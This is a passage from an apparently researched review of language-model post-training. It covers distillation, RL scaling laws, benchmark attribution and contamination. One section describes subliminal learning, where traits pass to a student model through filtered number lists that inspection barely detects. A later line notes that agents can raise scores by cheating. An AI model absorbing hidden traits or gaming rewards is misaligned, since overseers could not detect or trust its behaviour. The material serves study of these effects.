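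DeepSeek says distillation avoids the performance loss that often follows mixed reinforcement learning or merging weights, which is how the K2 Team combined its specialists. The chapters on V4's training and results don't report any experiment that tests this, such as training the same model with mixed reinforcement learning or comparing the specialists' scores with the final model's. V4 also has a new architecture and new pretraining data, so its lead over V3.2 can't settle the question. The results show that distillation works for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, but not that it works better than the stage it replaced.

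### Traits hidden in ordinary-looking data

A student may also pick up traits from its teacher that nobody meant to pass on. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

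Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect using 10,000 filtered outputs from each teacher. They also had teachers favour particular politicians. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on a neutral teacher's data. Inspecting the data would probably not have revealed the cause, since a simple classifier did barely better than chance at separating a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers.

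The effect was uneven, however. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, chess moves carried preferences more weakly than numbers did, and a Mistral model showed almost no effect.

The effect also depends on how the student trains. Many experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of that addition. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It was also sensitive to the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The figure before training was 8.9%.

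*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the lowest-rank LoRA adapter named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Both groups therefore found little or no transfer under full fine-tuning at this scale. But more unique examples strengthen the effect, and full fine-tuning needs orders of magnitude more of them to produce it, so developers who fine-tune on very large synthetic datasets can't assume they are safe.

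*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker trait transfer between different models than between copies of the same one. This offers little protection in a pipeline like V4's, where all the specialists start from one base model, although the experiments used SFT and did not test on-policy distillation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly as later students trained on the output of earlier ones.

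In experiments by Feng and colleagues, standard penalties on large weight changes made the transfer stronger. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* suppressed the transfer without harming task performance, by limiting how far the student's internal activity could move in the direction associated with the trait. Developers can use this method only if they know which trait to look for.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more visible habit in commercial models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced much of the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for this personality had favoured responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other responses to the same prompts.

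OpenAI applied the reward only to responses in the Nerdy style, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that style. OpenAI attributes this partly to a feedback loop in which the rewarded habit became more common in rollouts, some rollouts became SFT data, and SFT strengthened the habit. It found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

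This fits the feedback loop but doesn't measure how much the reused data contributed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the creature words out of its training data, and used its coding tool's instructions to tell GPT-5.5 to avoid them. Searching for particular words was enough to find this habit but would not reveal a preference hidden in lists of numbers.

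## How gains scale with reinforcement learning compute

Developers have to decide how much compute to use for a reinforcement learning run before they know how well the model will do. For pretraining, they can forecast the result from small runs. Researchers have begun to do the same for reinforcement learning, but their forecasts have covered a much narrower range of compute.

### From power laws to a curve with a ceiling

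Pretraining loss follows a power law, such as Kang and colleagues' formula for synthetic data, loss = B / D^β + E. Similar formulas hold for model size and compute, so each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above E. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), the best-known laws for language models date from 2020 and 2022, and DeepSeek tested forecasts from such laws on larger runs in 2024.

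Reinforcement learning results usually take the form of a pass rate, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the pass rate before it starts. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so researchers call the formula a log-sigmoid law.

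The table gives three invented curves that all start at R₀ = 0.30. The first has A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | First curve | Steeper (B = 2) | Faster start, lower ceiling (A = 0.50, C_mid = 2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 160,000 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

On the first curve, the first 10,000 hours add 15 points, the next 30,000 add 9 and the next 120,000 add 4. The last curve is slightly ahead of the first at 10,000 hours but 5 points behind at 40,000, so a developer who compared them at 10,000 hours would choose the worse method for a long run. Khatri and colleagues saw this with real training methods. Small batches, for example, looked better early and then fell behind.

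### A run of 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 problems and measured the model's pass rate on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each problem. The fitted curves therefore describe performance on new problems from the same collection as the training problems (in-distribution performance).

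The researchers started from GRPO with DAPO's clipping and changed one design choice at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL. In the largest run, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

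| Choice | Effect on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| Larger model | higher ceiling; Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute |
| Longer responses (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | slower start, higher ceiling |
| GSPO or CISPO instead of DAPO's loss | higher ceiling |
| Greater numerical precision in the last layer | ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
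| Dropping problems once the model passes them 90% of the time | higher ceiling |
| Generating rollouts continuously instead of in batches | similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, or not | little difference |
| More attempts at fewer problems, with the same total | almost no difference |

Some of these results changed when the researchers started from the finished method, undid one choice at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Going back to DAPO's loss, for instance, lowered the exponent B from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely moved the ceiling. The precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped Scout. This is probably because several of the fixes reduce the same instability, so the others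 compensate when one is missing. There is better evidence that increasing model size, response length or batch size raises the ceiling, since the researchers varied these with the full method in place.

The ceiling is also the hardest part of the curve to measure, because most runs stop well before reaching it. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so differences smaller than that mean little.

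Scores on AIME 2024 rose along with the pass rate on the held-out problems. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out pass rate kept rising. An accurate forecast of the held-out pass rate can therefore mislead a developer who cares about other tasks.

### Forecasts for other kinds of task

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on outside benchmarks. At the University of California, Berkeley, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Besides the log-sigmoid law, they tried a simpler log-linear one:

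R(C) = R₀ + B × log(C / C_ref)

where C_ref is a reference amount of compute and R₀ is now the score at that amount. Each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, without limit.

Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. For mathematics, and for the average over all benchmarks, the forecasts remained reliable up to about twice that compute. They were less reliable for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more during training. The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The scores of the model also trained on code began to level off, so the log-sigmoid law predicted its later scores better.

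Forecasting performance at twice the compute is a weak test of which law is right. On the first invented curve above, a log-linear forecast made at 10,000 GPU-hours gives 0.502 at 20,000 hours, close to the true value of 0.500. At 160,000 hours it gives 0.66, above the ceiling of 0.60. Cheng and colleagues also derived both laws from a simplified model in which training shifts probability between existing strategies. Each law is accurate over a limited stretch of training, which explains why both fit well but gives no reason to trust either far outside the data.

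Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied reinforcement learning without language models, training small networks from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score was hard to forecast, so they converted scores into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, counting a win when one agent scored higher than another on the same level. These ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. At 100 times the compute used to fit the trend, the agents were rated about 80 points below the forecast. An agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one about 61% of the time.

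In Craftax, the trend did not hold at every budget. The larger of two networks was ahead at one budget, the smaller was ahead at three times that budget, and the larger led again at ten times. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because of how the game rewards agents. Agents first learn to fight enemies, then learn that entering a dungeon earns more reward and stop fighting. Because they replace one skill with another, they don't need a larger network, and the smaller one gets more practice for the same compute. The researchers therefore argue against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary environments. Their explanation is a conjecture, and the algorithm differs from those used for language models. But environments for language model agents can also contain several sources of reward that compete in this way, and the smooth curves for language models come mostly from mathematics tasks.

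### One bit per rollout

Another line of argument starts from how little a pass/fail reward can teach. A bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a model passes a task with probability p, the result of one rollout carries on average

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.14 at 2%. A failure that everyone expected reveals almost nothing.

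In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model receives per token in reinforcement learning and in pretraining. Picking one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, but a model late in pretraining can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token gives it about 3 bits. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward worth at most 1 bit. That is no more than 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For an agent task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is about three million.

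Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less from either source. Partial credit can raise the limit for reinforcement learning. He adds that information about whether an attempt succeeded is more valuable than the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He suggests that the shortage of information will make the gains narrow, with models improving greatly on the tasks developers train them on and much less on everything else.

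*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, builds on the point about value. Most of the information in pretraining text is irrelevant to any given task, while the reward carries little information but all of it concerns success. If the amount of information were what mattered, SFT on a model's own successful rollouts should beat reinforcement learning, because it scores every token, but in practice it usually does worse. The author accepts that a few bits can't teach a model a language from scratch. On this view, reinforcement learning can change a model only slightly, so mid-training has to bring it close enough first.

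In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show how short that distance can be. They froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Fixed matrices spread these numbers across the model's layers. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after GRPO.

| Parameters trained | Average score |
|---|---|
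| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Training just thirteen parameters achieved about two-thirds of the full gain. Even a short run supplies far more information than these parameters can hold. The researchers trained on GSM8K's 7,500 school word problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, so the rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits.

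With 13 trainable parameters, the model scored 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning but only 83% after SFT. Morris and colleagues give the same explanation as the essay, that SFT has to store irrelevant details of the example solutions along with the useful ones. But the SFT examples were not the model's own responses, so unfamiliar wording may account for some of the gap. The size of the gain on GSM8K is also unclear, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case training had to change very little. The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of information can produce a large gain, at least on tasks the model can nearly do already.

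### How steep the curves are for commercial models

When each rollout provides little information, every gain takes a lot of compute, but this doesn't determine the slope of the scaling curve. Returns diminish faster only if the information per unit of compute keeps falling as training continues. Longer rollouts reduce the information per unit of compute, and harder tasks usually need them.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the slope for commercial models from OpenAI's published charts. On AIME, using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. In a later chart covering both o1 and o3, 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs 10,000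 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much compute used to answer questions.

He then extends the estimate to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Other researchers have estimated that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does, matching the step would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. This figure combines two rough estimates from different settings, one based partly on board games, so it could be wrong by a large factor.

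In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra compute at the time of use often improves performance more than extra reinforcement learning does, but questions the factor of 10,000. The charts contain few data points, and outsiders don't know how OpenAI set up the runs. Better algorithms also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as plain GRPO's, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same gain, so the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. People outside the companies don't know whether newer methods there have achieved this.

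Ord is also concerned that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models use much longer reasoning, which users pay for with every question. In one comparison of two Anthropic models, the reasoning was about 30 times as long. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI also notes that smaller, cheaper models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other use, so the real fall in cost may be slower.

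### What developers have disclosed

Ord's forecast depends on how much compute already goes to reinforcement learning. Some of the figures come from the developers and others from outsiders' readings of charts.

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 3.75% of the pretraining compute | Khatri and colleagues, from DeepSeek's published figures |
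| OpenAI o3 (2025) | about 10 times as much as o1 | OpenAI's chart; the share of the total is undisclosed |
| xAI Grok 4 (2025) | about equal to pretraining | Ord's reading of a chart in xAI's launch video |
| OpenAI GPT-5 (2025) | perhaps 10 times as much as o3 | Ord's inference from how many tokens each model needs |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | more than 10% of the pretraining cost, for all post-training | DeepSeek's report |
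| K2-Horizon flagship (2026) | 4.7 days of training; most compute went to pretraining | the K2 Team's report |

The rows aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 covers SFT and distillation as well as reinforcement learning. The shares also depend on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or calculations. Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of GPU-hours because generating text one token at a time uses a processor less efficiently than pretraining does. In November 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were spending nearly as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, but none of the three had confirmed it.

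Reinforcement learning's share of training compute determines how much a further increase adds to the total. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only about 9%. The early gains therefore required little extra compute, even if the curve is shallow. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten.

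### Dividing a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a better starting model and a longer reinforcement learning run. Testing many combinations with large language models would be too expensive, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess instead. The researchers pretrained small networks on records of human games, fine-tuned them to consider lines of play before moving, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. A network earned a reward only if it got every move in a puzzle right.

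With a small total budget, it was best to use almost all of it for pretraining, because a longer reinforcement learning run couldn't make up for weak pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a network with 20 million parameters. Networks with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more games improved faster. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern on mathematics, after pretraining on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

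The best split also depends on how the developer measures success. The rising share applies to puzzles solved on the first attempt. When Shen and colleagues counted puzzles that a network solved at least once in 16 attempts, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger networks, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute. The largest network had 680 million parameters, so the percentages can't be applied to a frontier model.

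## What the measured gains are, and how far they can be trusted

A new release usually differs from its predecessor in size, data, post-training and how much it reasons before answering. Readers can't tell from a higher benchmark score which of these changes produced it. Better evidence comes from open projects that start with one base model and publish its scores after each stage of post-training.

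### One base model, scored after each stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI after SFT, after preference tuning and at two points in reinforcement learning. The first release, Olmo 3, had 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and Olmo 3.1 continued the same run to 2,300.

| Skill | Benchmark | After SFT | After preference tuning | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
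|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Checkable instructions | IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Checkable instructions | IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Recall of facts | PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Graduate science | GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
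| Chat | AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Reinforcement learning added 7.4 points on AIME 2025 and 33.7 on IFBench. It added only 1.4 in programming, lowered factual recall by 6.1, and erased the entire gain in chat from preference tuning. The MATH score hardly changed, but it was already 95.6 after SFT, which left little room for improvement.

Some of these changes are too small to interpret. The researchers ran each benchmark three times on 14 models and found a typical standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, 0.5 on AIME 2024 and 0.2 on PopQA. The difference between two GPQA scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points, so none of the GPQA changes stands out clearly from the noise. The fall on PopQA is clearly larger than the noise on that benchmark. These repeats measure only the randomness of testing, and scores might vary more if the training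 were also repeated.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), on another fully open family, gives similar figures for a 70-billion-parameter model. Its developers put reinforcement learning before preference tuning.

| Benchmark | After SFT | Change from RL | Further change from preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 38.0 | +7.8 | +7.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 54.2 | +2.2 | +5.8 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 43.3 | +0.2 | +12.5 |
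| MMLU (knowledge) | 75.1 | −3.1 | +5.2 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.5 | +7.3 | −1.0 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 22.6 | +3.3 | +33.5 |
| Average of 37 development benchmarks | 52.2 | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| Average of 6 held-out benchmarks | 53.2 | +2.5 | +0.7 |

In both models, reinforcement learning helped most with mathematics and checkable instructions and did little for programming. The last two rows of the table show whether the gains extend beyond the benchmarks that guided development. The Apertus developers never looked at the held-out benchmarks when choosing between versions of the model. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning also appeared on the held-out benchmarks, but little of the gain from preference tuning did. The comparison is slightly unfair to preference tuning, which helped most with chat and tool use, because the held-out set tests neither. Part of the chat gain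 may also come from a model judge favouring longer responses, since the average response grew from 253 to 495 tokens.

A training stage's contribution depends on the stages before it. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their model more after preference tuning than directly after SFT. The changes in these tables therefore apply to one order of training, and each stage could contribute a different amount in another order.

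### Agent tasks

The fullest public record for agent tasks comes from Amazon. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and applied supervised fine-tuning followed by seven stages of reinforcement learning. It measured each stage on the benchmarks that stage targeted.

| Stage | Benchmark | Before the stage | After the stage | Final model |
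|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | AIME 2025 | 90.8 | 88.0 | 88.3 |
| Reasoning | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Instruction following | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| General agent | Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 | 85.3 |
| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Coding agent | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.8 | 40.2 | 42.7 |
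| Search agent | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 | 37.1 |

The coding-agent stage added 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, or 11 of the 500 tasks, some of which have flawed tests. Two stages later, the score was back at 65.6, the level the model had reached before any reinforcement learning on software repair. It had probably reached that level because its supervised fine-tuning data included about 549,000 coding-agent examples. On AIME 2025, the model scored 90.8 after supervised fine-tuning alone, and the reasoning stage lowered the score slightly.

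Part of the gain attributed to SFT in the tables comes from reinforcement learning, passed on by distillation, because the SFT data contain solutions from other models that had already been trained with it. Chang and colleagues used public datasets with responses from DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models, and Ettinger and colleagues generated many of their solutions with R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The figures are therefore not enough to conclude that SFT matters more than reinforcement learning.

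This may also explain why developers' reports disagree. ChinaTalk notes that Mistral Large 4 gained more from reinforcement learning, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to gain more from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It suggests that Chinese laboratories may distil more. A model already trained to imitate a stronger one has less left to gain from reinforcement learning.

### What pretraining still supplies

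Recall of facts barely benefits from any of these stages. *DeepSeek-V4* compares three base models, before post-training, under the same test conditions.

| | V3.2-Base | V4-Flash-Base | V4-Pro-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters active for each token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
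| FACTS Parametric (facts from memory) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

From V3.2 to V4-Pro, the score on SimpleQA-Verified almost doubled, while MATH rose by four points and BigCodeBench fell by nearly five. DeepSeek changed the model's size, architecture and training data together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Comparing V4-Pro with V4-Flash helps isolate the effect of size, because the two models share most of their design and trained on similar amounts of data, 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens. V4-Pro scores 25 points higher on SimpleQA-Verified and 7 higher on MATH, which suggests that most of the improvement in factual recall came from size. But V4-Flash slightly beats V3.2 on factual questions with less than half the parameters, so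 the newer data and architecture probably helped too.

DeepSeek reports that after post-training, V4-Flash performs comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it can reason for longer, but still does worse on knowledge. A longer chain of reasoning can make up for a weaker first guess at a proof, but it can't recover a fact that the weights don't contain, such as the birthplace of a minor poet.

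The base models' MATH scores also show how much post-training adds in mathematics. V4-Pro-Base scored 64.5 with four worked examples in its prompt. Olmo 3.1, which has a fiftieth of the parameters but has been post-trained, scored 96.2 with up to 32,768 tokens to work in. The test conditions differ too much for an exact comparison, but Olmo 3.1 does not outscore V4-Pro-Base on the knowledge benchmarks.

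### The trend across the industry

Epoch AI tracks progress with a Capabilities Index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The timing roughly fits the arrival of reasoning models. April 2024 is five months before o1-preview, but the estimated date isn't precise to the month because the trend is fitted to occasional releases.

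Timing alone can't show that reinforcement learning caused the gains. Developers also improved their base models and data over the same period, and the new models used far more compute to answer each question. The extra compute can make a large difference. Extended reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model's score from 41.2 to 57.3 on MATH and from 7.5 to 22.9 on AIME 2024. Without extended reasoning, the reinforcement learning stage had added only 4.5 points on MATH. The effects of reinforcement learning and extra compute are also hard to separate, because training may be what makes a long chain of reasoning useful.

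ChinaTalk claims that successive releases within one generation, such as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, share a base model, and that all the improvement therefore comes from post-training. The companies disclose too little for outsiders to confirm this. Even if it is right, it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, because post-training also includes SFT and distillation, and the later release may reason for longer.

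### Random and wrong rewards

The strongest challenge to reported gains came from experiments with random or incorrect rewards. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that models such as Qwen2.5-Math still improved substantially at mathematics when trained with these rewards, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts. Models from other families did not show the same gains.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested three such rewards:

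| Reward | Response that earns 1 |
|---|---|
| Random | any response, with a probability of 50% |
| Inverted | any wrong answer |
| Majority-wrong | the wrong answer that the model gives most often |

The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that a model will make no progress when trained on a random reward, because Youden's index J is 0, and will get worse when trained on an inverted one, because J is −1. If a Qwen model improves anyway, the improvement can't come from information in the reward about which answers are right.

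*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains from random or wrong rewards to contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data. It found that Qwen2.5 models could often complete questions from older mathematics benchmarks after seeing only the first part. If a model has memorised the answers, almost any training that pushes it towards its usual way of writing solutions might lead it to produce them. To test this, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. On these problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

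*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for the memorised answers inside the network. It treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumption is weak because the model can also go from wrong to right by formatting its answer better or by sampling a better attempt by chance.

Formatting could also explain the measured gains. Ettinger and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which correcting the prompt template improved scores more than reinforcement learning did. If researchers test a base model with an unsuitable prompt, its starting score is too low. Training with any reward can then appear to teach the model mathematics when it only restores the expected format.

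*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes another mechanism, in which clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy. A policy with lower entropy gives its most common answer more consistently. That can raise accuracy without any new information, because a model's most common answer is often better than a single attempt. For R1-Zero, taking the most common of 16 answers added nine points on AIME 2024, and a model that learned only to repeat its most common answer would gain as much. On problems where that answer is wrong, the same change would make the error permanent, and the paper warns that low entropy is no substitute for informative rewards.

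The paper used datasets that don't appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources, so its authors believe contamination did not affect the experiments. But outsiders can check only the sources Alibaba listed. Contamination, formatting and lower entropy could also all contribute to the same gain.

Researchers often train a Qwen model and report a higher score on an old mathematics benchmark. These experiments show that such a gain isn't evidence that the verifier taught the model anything unless a control run with random rewards does clearly worse. A new algorithm tested only this way, without the control, may owe its advantage to the same effect.

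These results don't show that correct rewards are unnecessary. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, reference answers that were truly wrong clearly harmed performance, and R1-Zero did well on an olympiad held after its pretraining data ended. Olmo 3.1 also gained 33.7 points in following checkable instructions, which memorised mathematics answers can't explain.

### Test problems in the training data

Developers look for contamination by searching their training data for phrases from the benchmarks. Chang and colleagues and Ettinger and colleagues both searched for eight-word sequences, and removed any training example that contained at least half of the sequences they checked from a test problem. A paraphrased or translated test problem can pass this filter.

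For mathematics and science, Chang and colleagues searched more thoroughly. They checked every eight-word phrase and found 26 matching pairs of training and test problems. They then used a language model to find training examples with a similar meaning, read the closest ones themselves and confirmed another 42 pairs. The phrase search had missed more than half of the 68 matches. Most were AIME 2024 problems, copied exactly or with slightly different formatting, in public datasets that other developers may use without such a search. Another 3,321 training examples, all from one synthetic collection, overlapped with Terminal-Bench 2.0. The search also produced false matches, including 11,874 with SWE-bench Verified that came from ordinary testing code.

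A safer test uses problems written after the model's training data was collected. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 70.3 on AIME 2024 and 56.3 on AIME 2025, an exam held shortly after the model's release. Olmo 3.1, which came out after both exams, scored 80.6 and 78.1. The distilled model's larger drop may mean that it trained on some of the 2024 problems, or that Olmo trained on discussions of the 2025 problems that its filter missed. The newer exam may also be harder for a weaker model. Only the distilled model's 56.3 is safe from contamination, because those problems were not available when it was trained.

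Even a new exam covers familiar types of problem, and 30 questions give only a rough measure. Problems can be generated in any number, as in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, but they tend to be simpler and more uniform than real ones.

### Attributing a gain

A fair test of a training stage changes only that stage. To measure the effect of pretraining, Shen and colleagues took copies of one small language model at different points in its pretraining and put each through the same later stages. Such a comparison also needs enough training and repeated runs. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) ran 20 steps of GRPO on versions of a model with and without mid-training. The mid-trained version stayed about two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified, but each version had only one run, so the paper concludes only that the lead survives the start of reinforcement learning.

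Random rewards affected Qwen models more than others, so researchers need to test a result on at least one other model family and include a random-reward control. They also need to use problems newer than the training data and read the successful rollouts, since an agent can raise its score by cheating. A higher score on the first attempt may reflect more reliable use of an existing skill, so checking for a new skill requires a comparison over many attempts.

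The models also need to be tested with the same token limit, number of attempts and reasoning mode. Reinforcement learning raised the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 89.6 to 91.8 without extended reasoning, but with extended reasoning the score fell from 65.0 to 37.5. The test setup can also change a score more than a training stage does. The finished 8-billion-parameter model scores 85.5 on HumanEval in one of the Apertus developers' tables and 68.8 in another, both without extended reasoning, although the two tables agree closely on most other benchmarks.

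Comparisons between training methods also need equal training budgets. Reinforcement learning often gets many more model-written solutions than the SFT run it is compared with. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gave SFT a carefully mixed dataset and the same rollout budget as reinforcement learning, and found that SFT could then generalise better.

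## New abilities or better use of old ones

When first-attempt accuracy rises after training, the model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only have become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by giving the model hundreds of attempts at every problem, both before and after training.

### Pass@k

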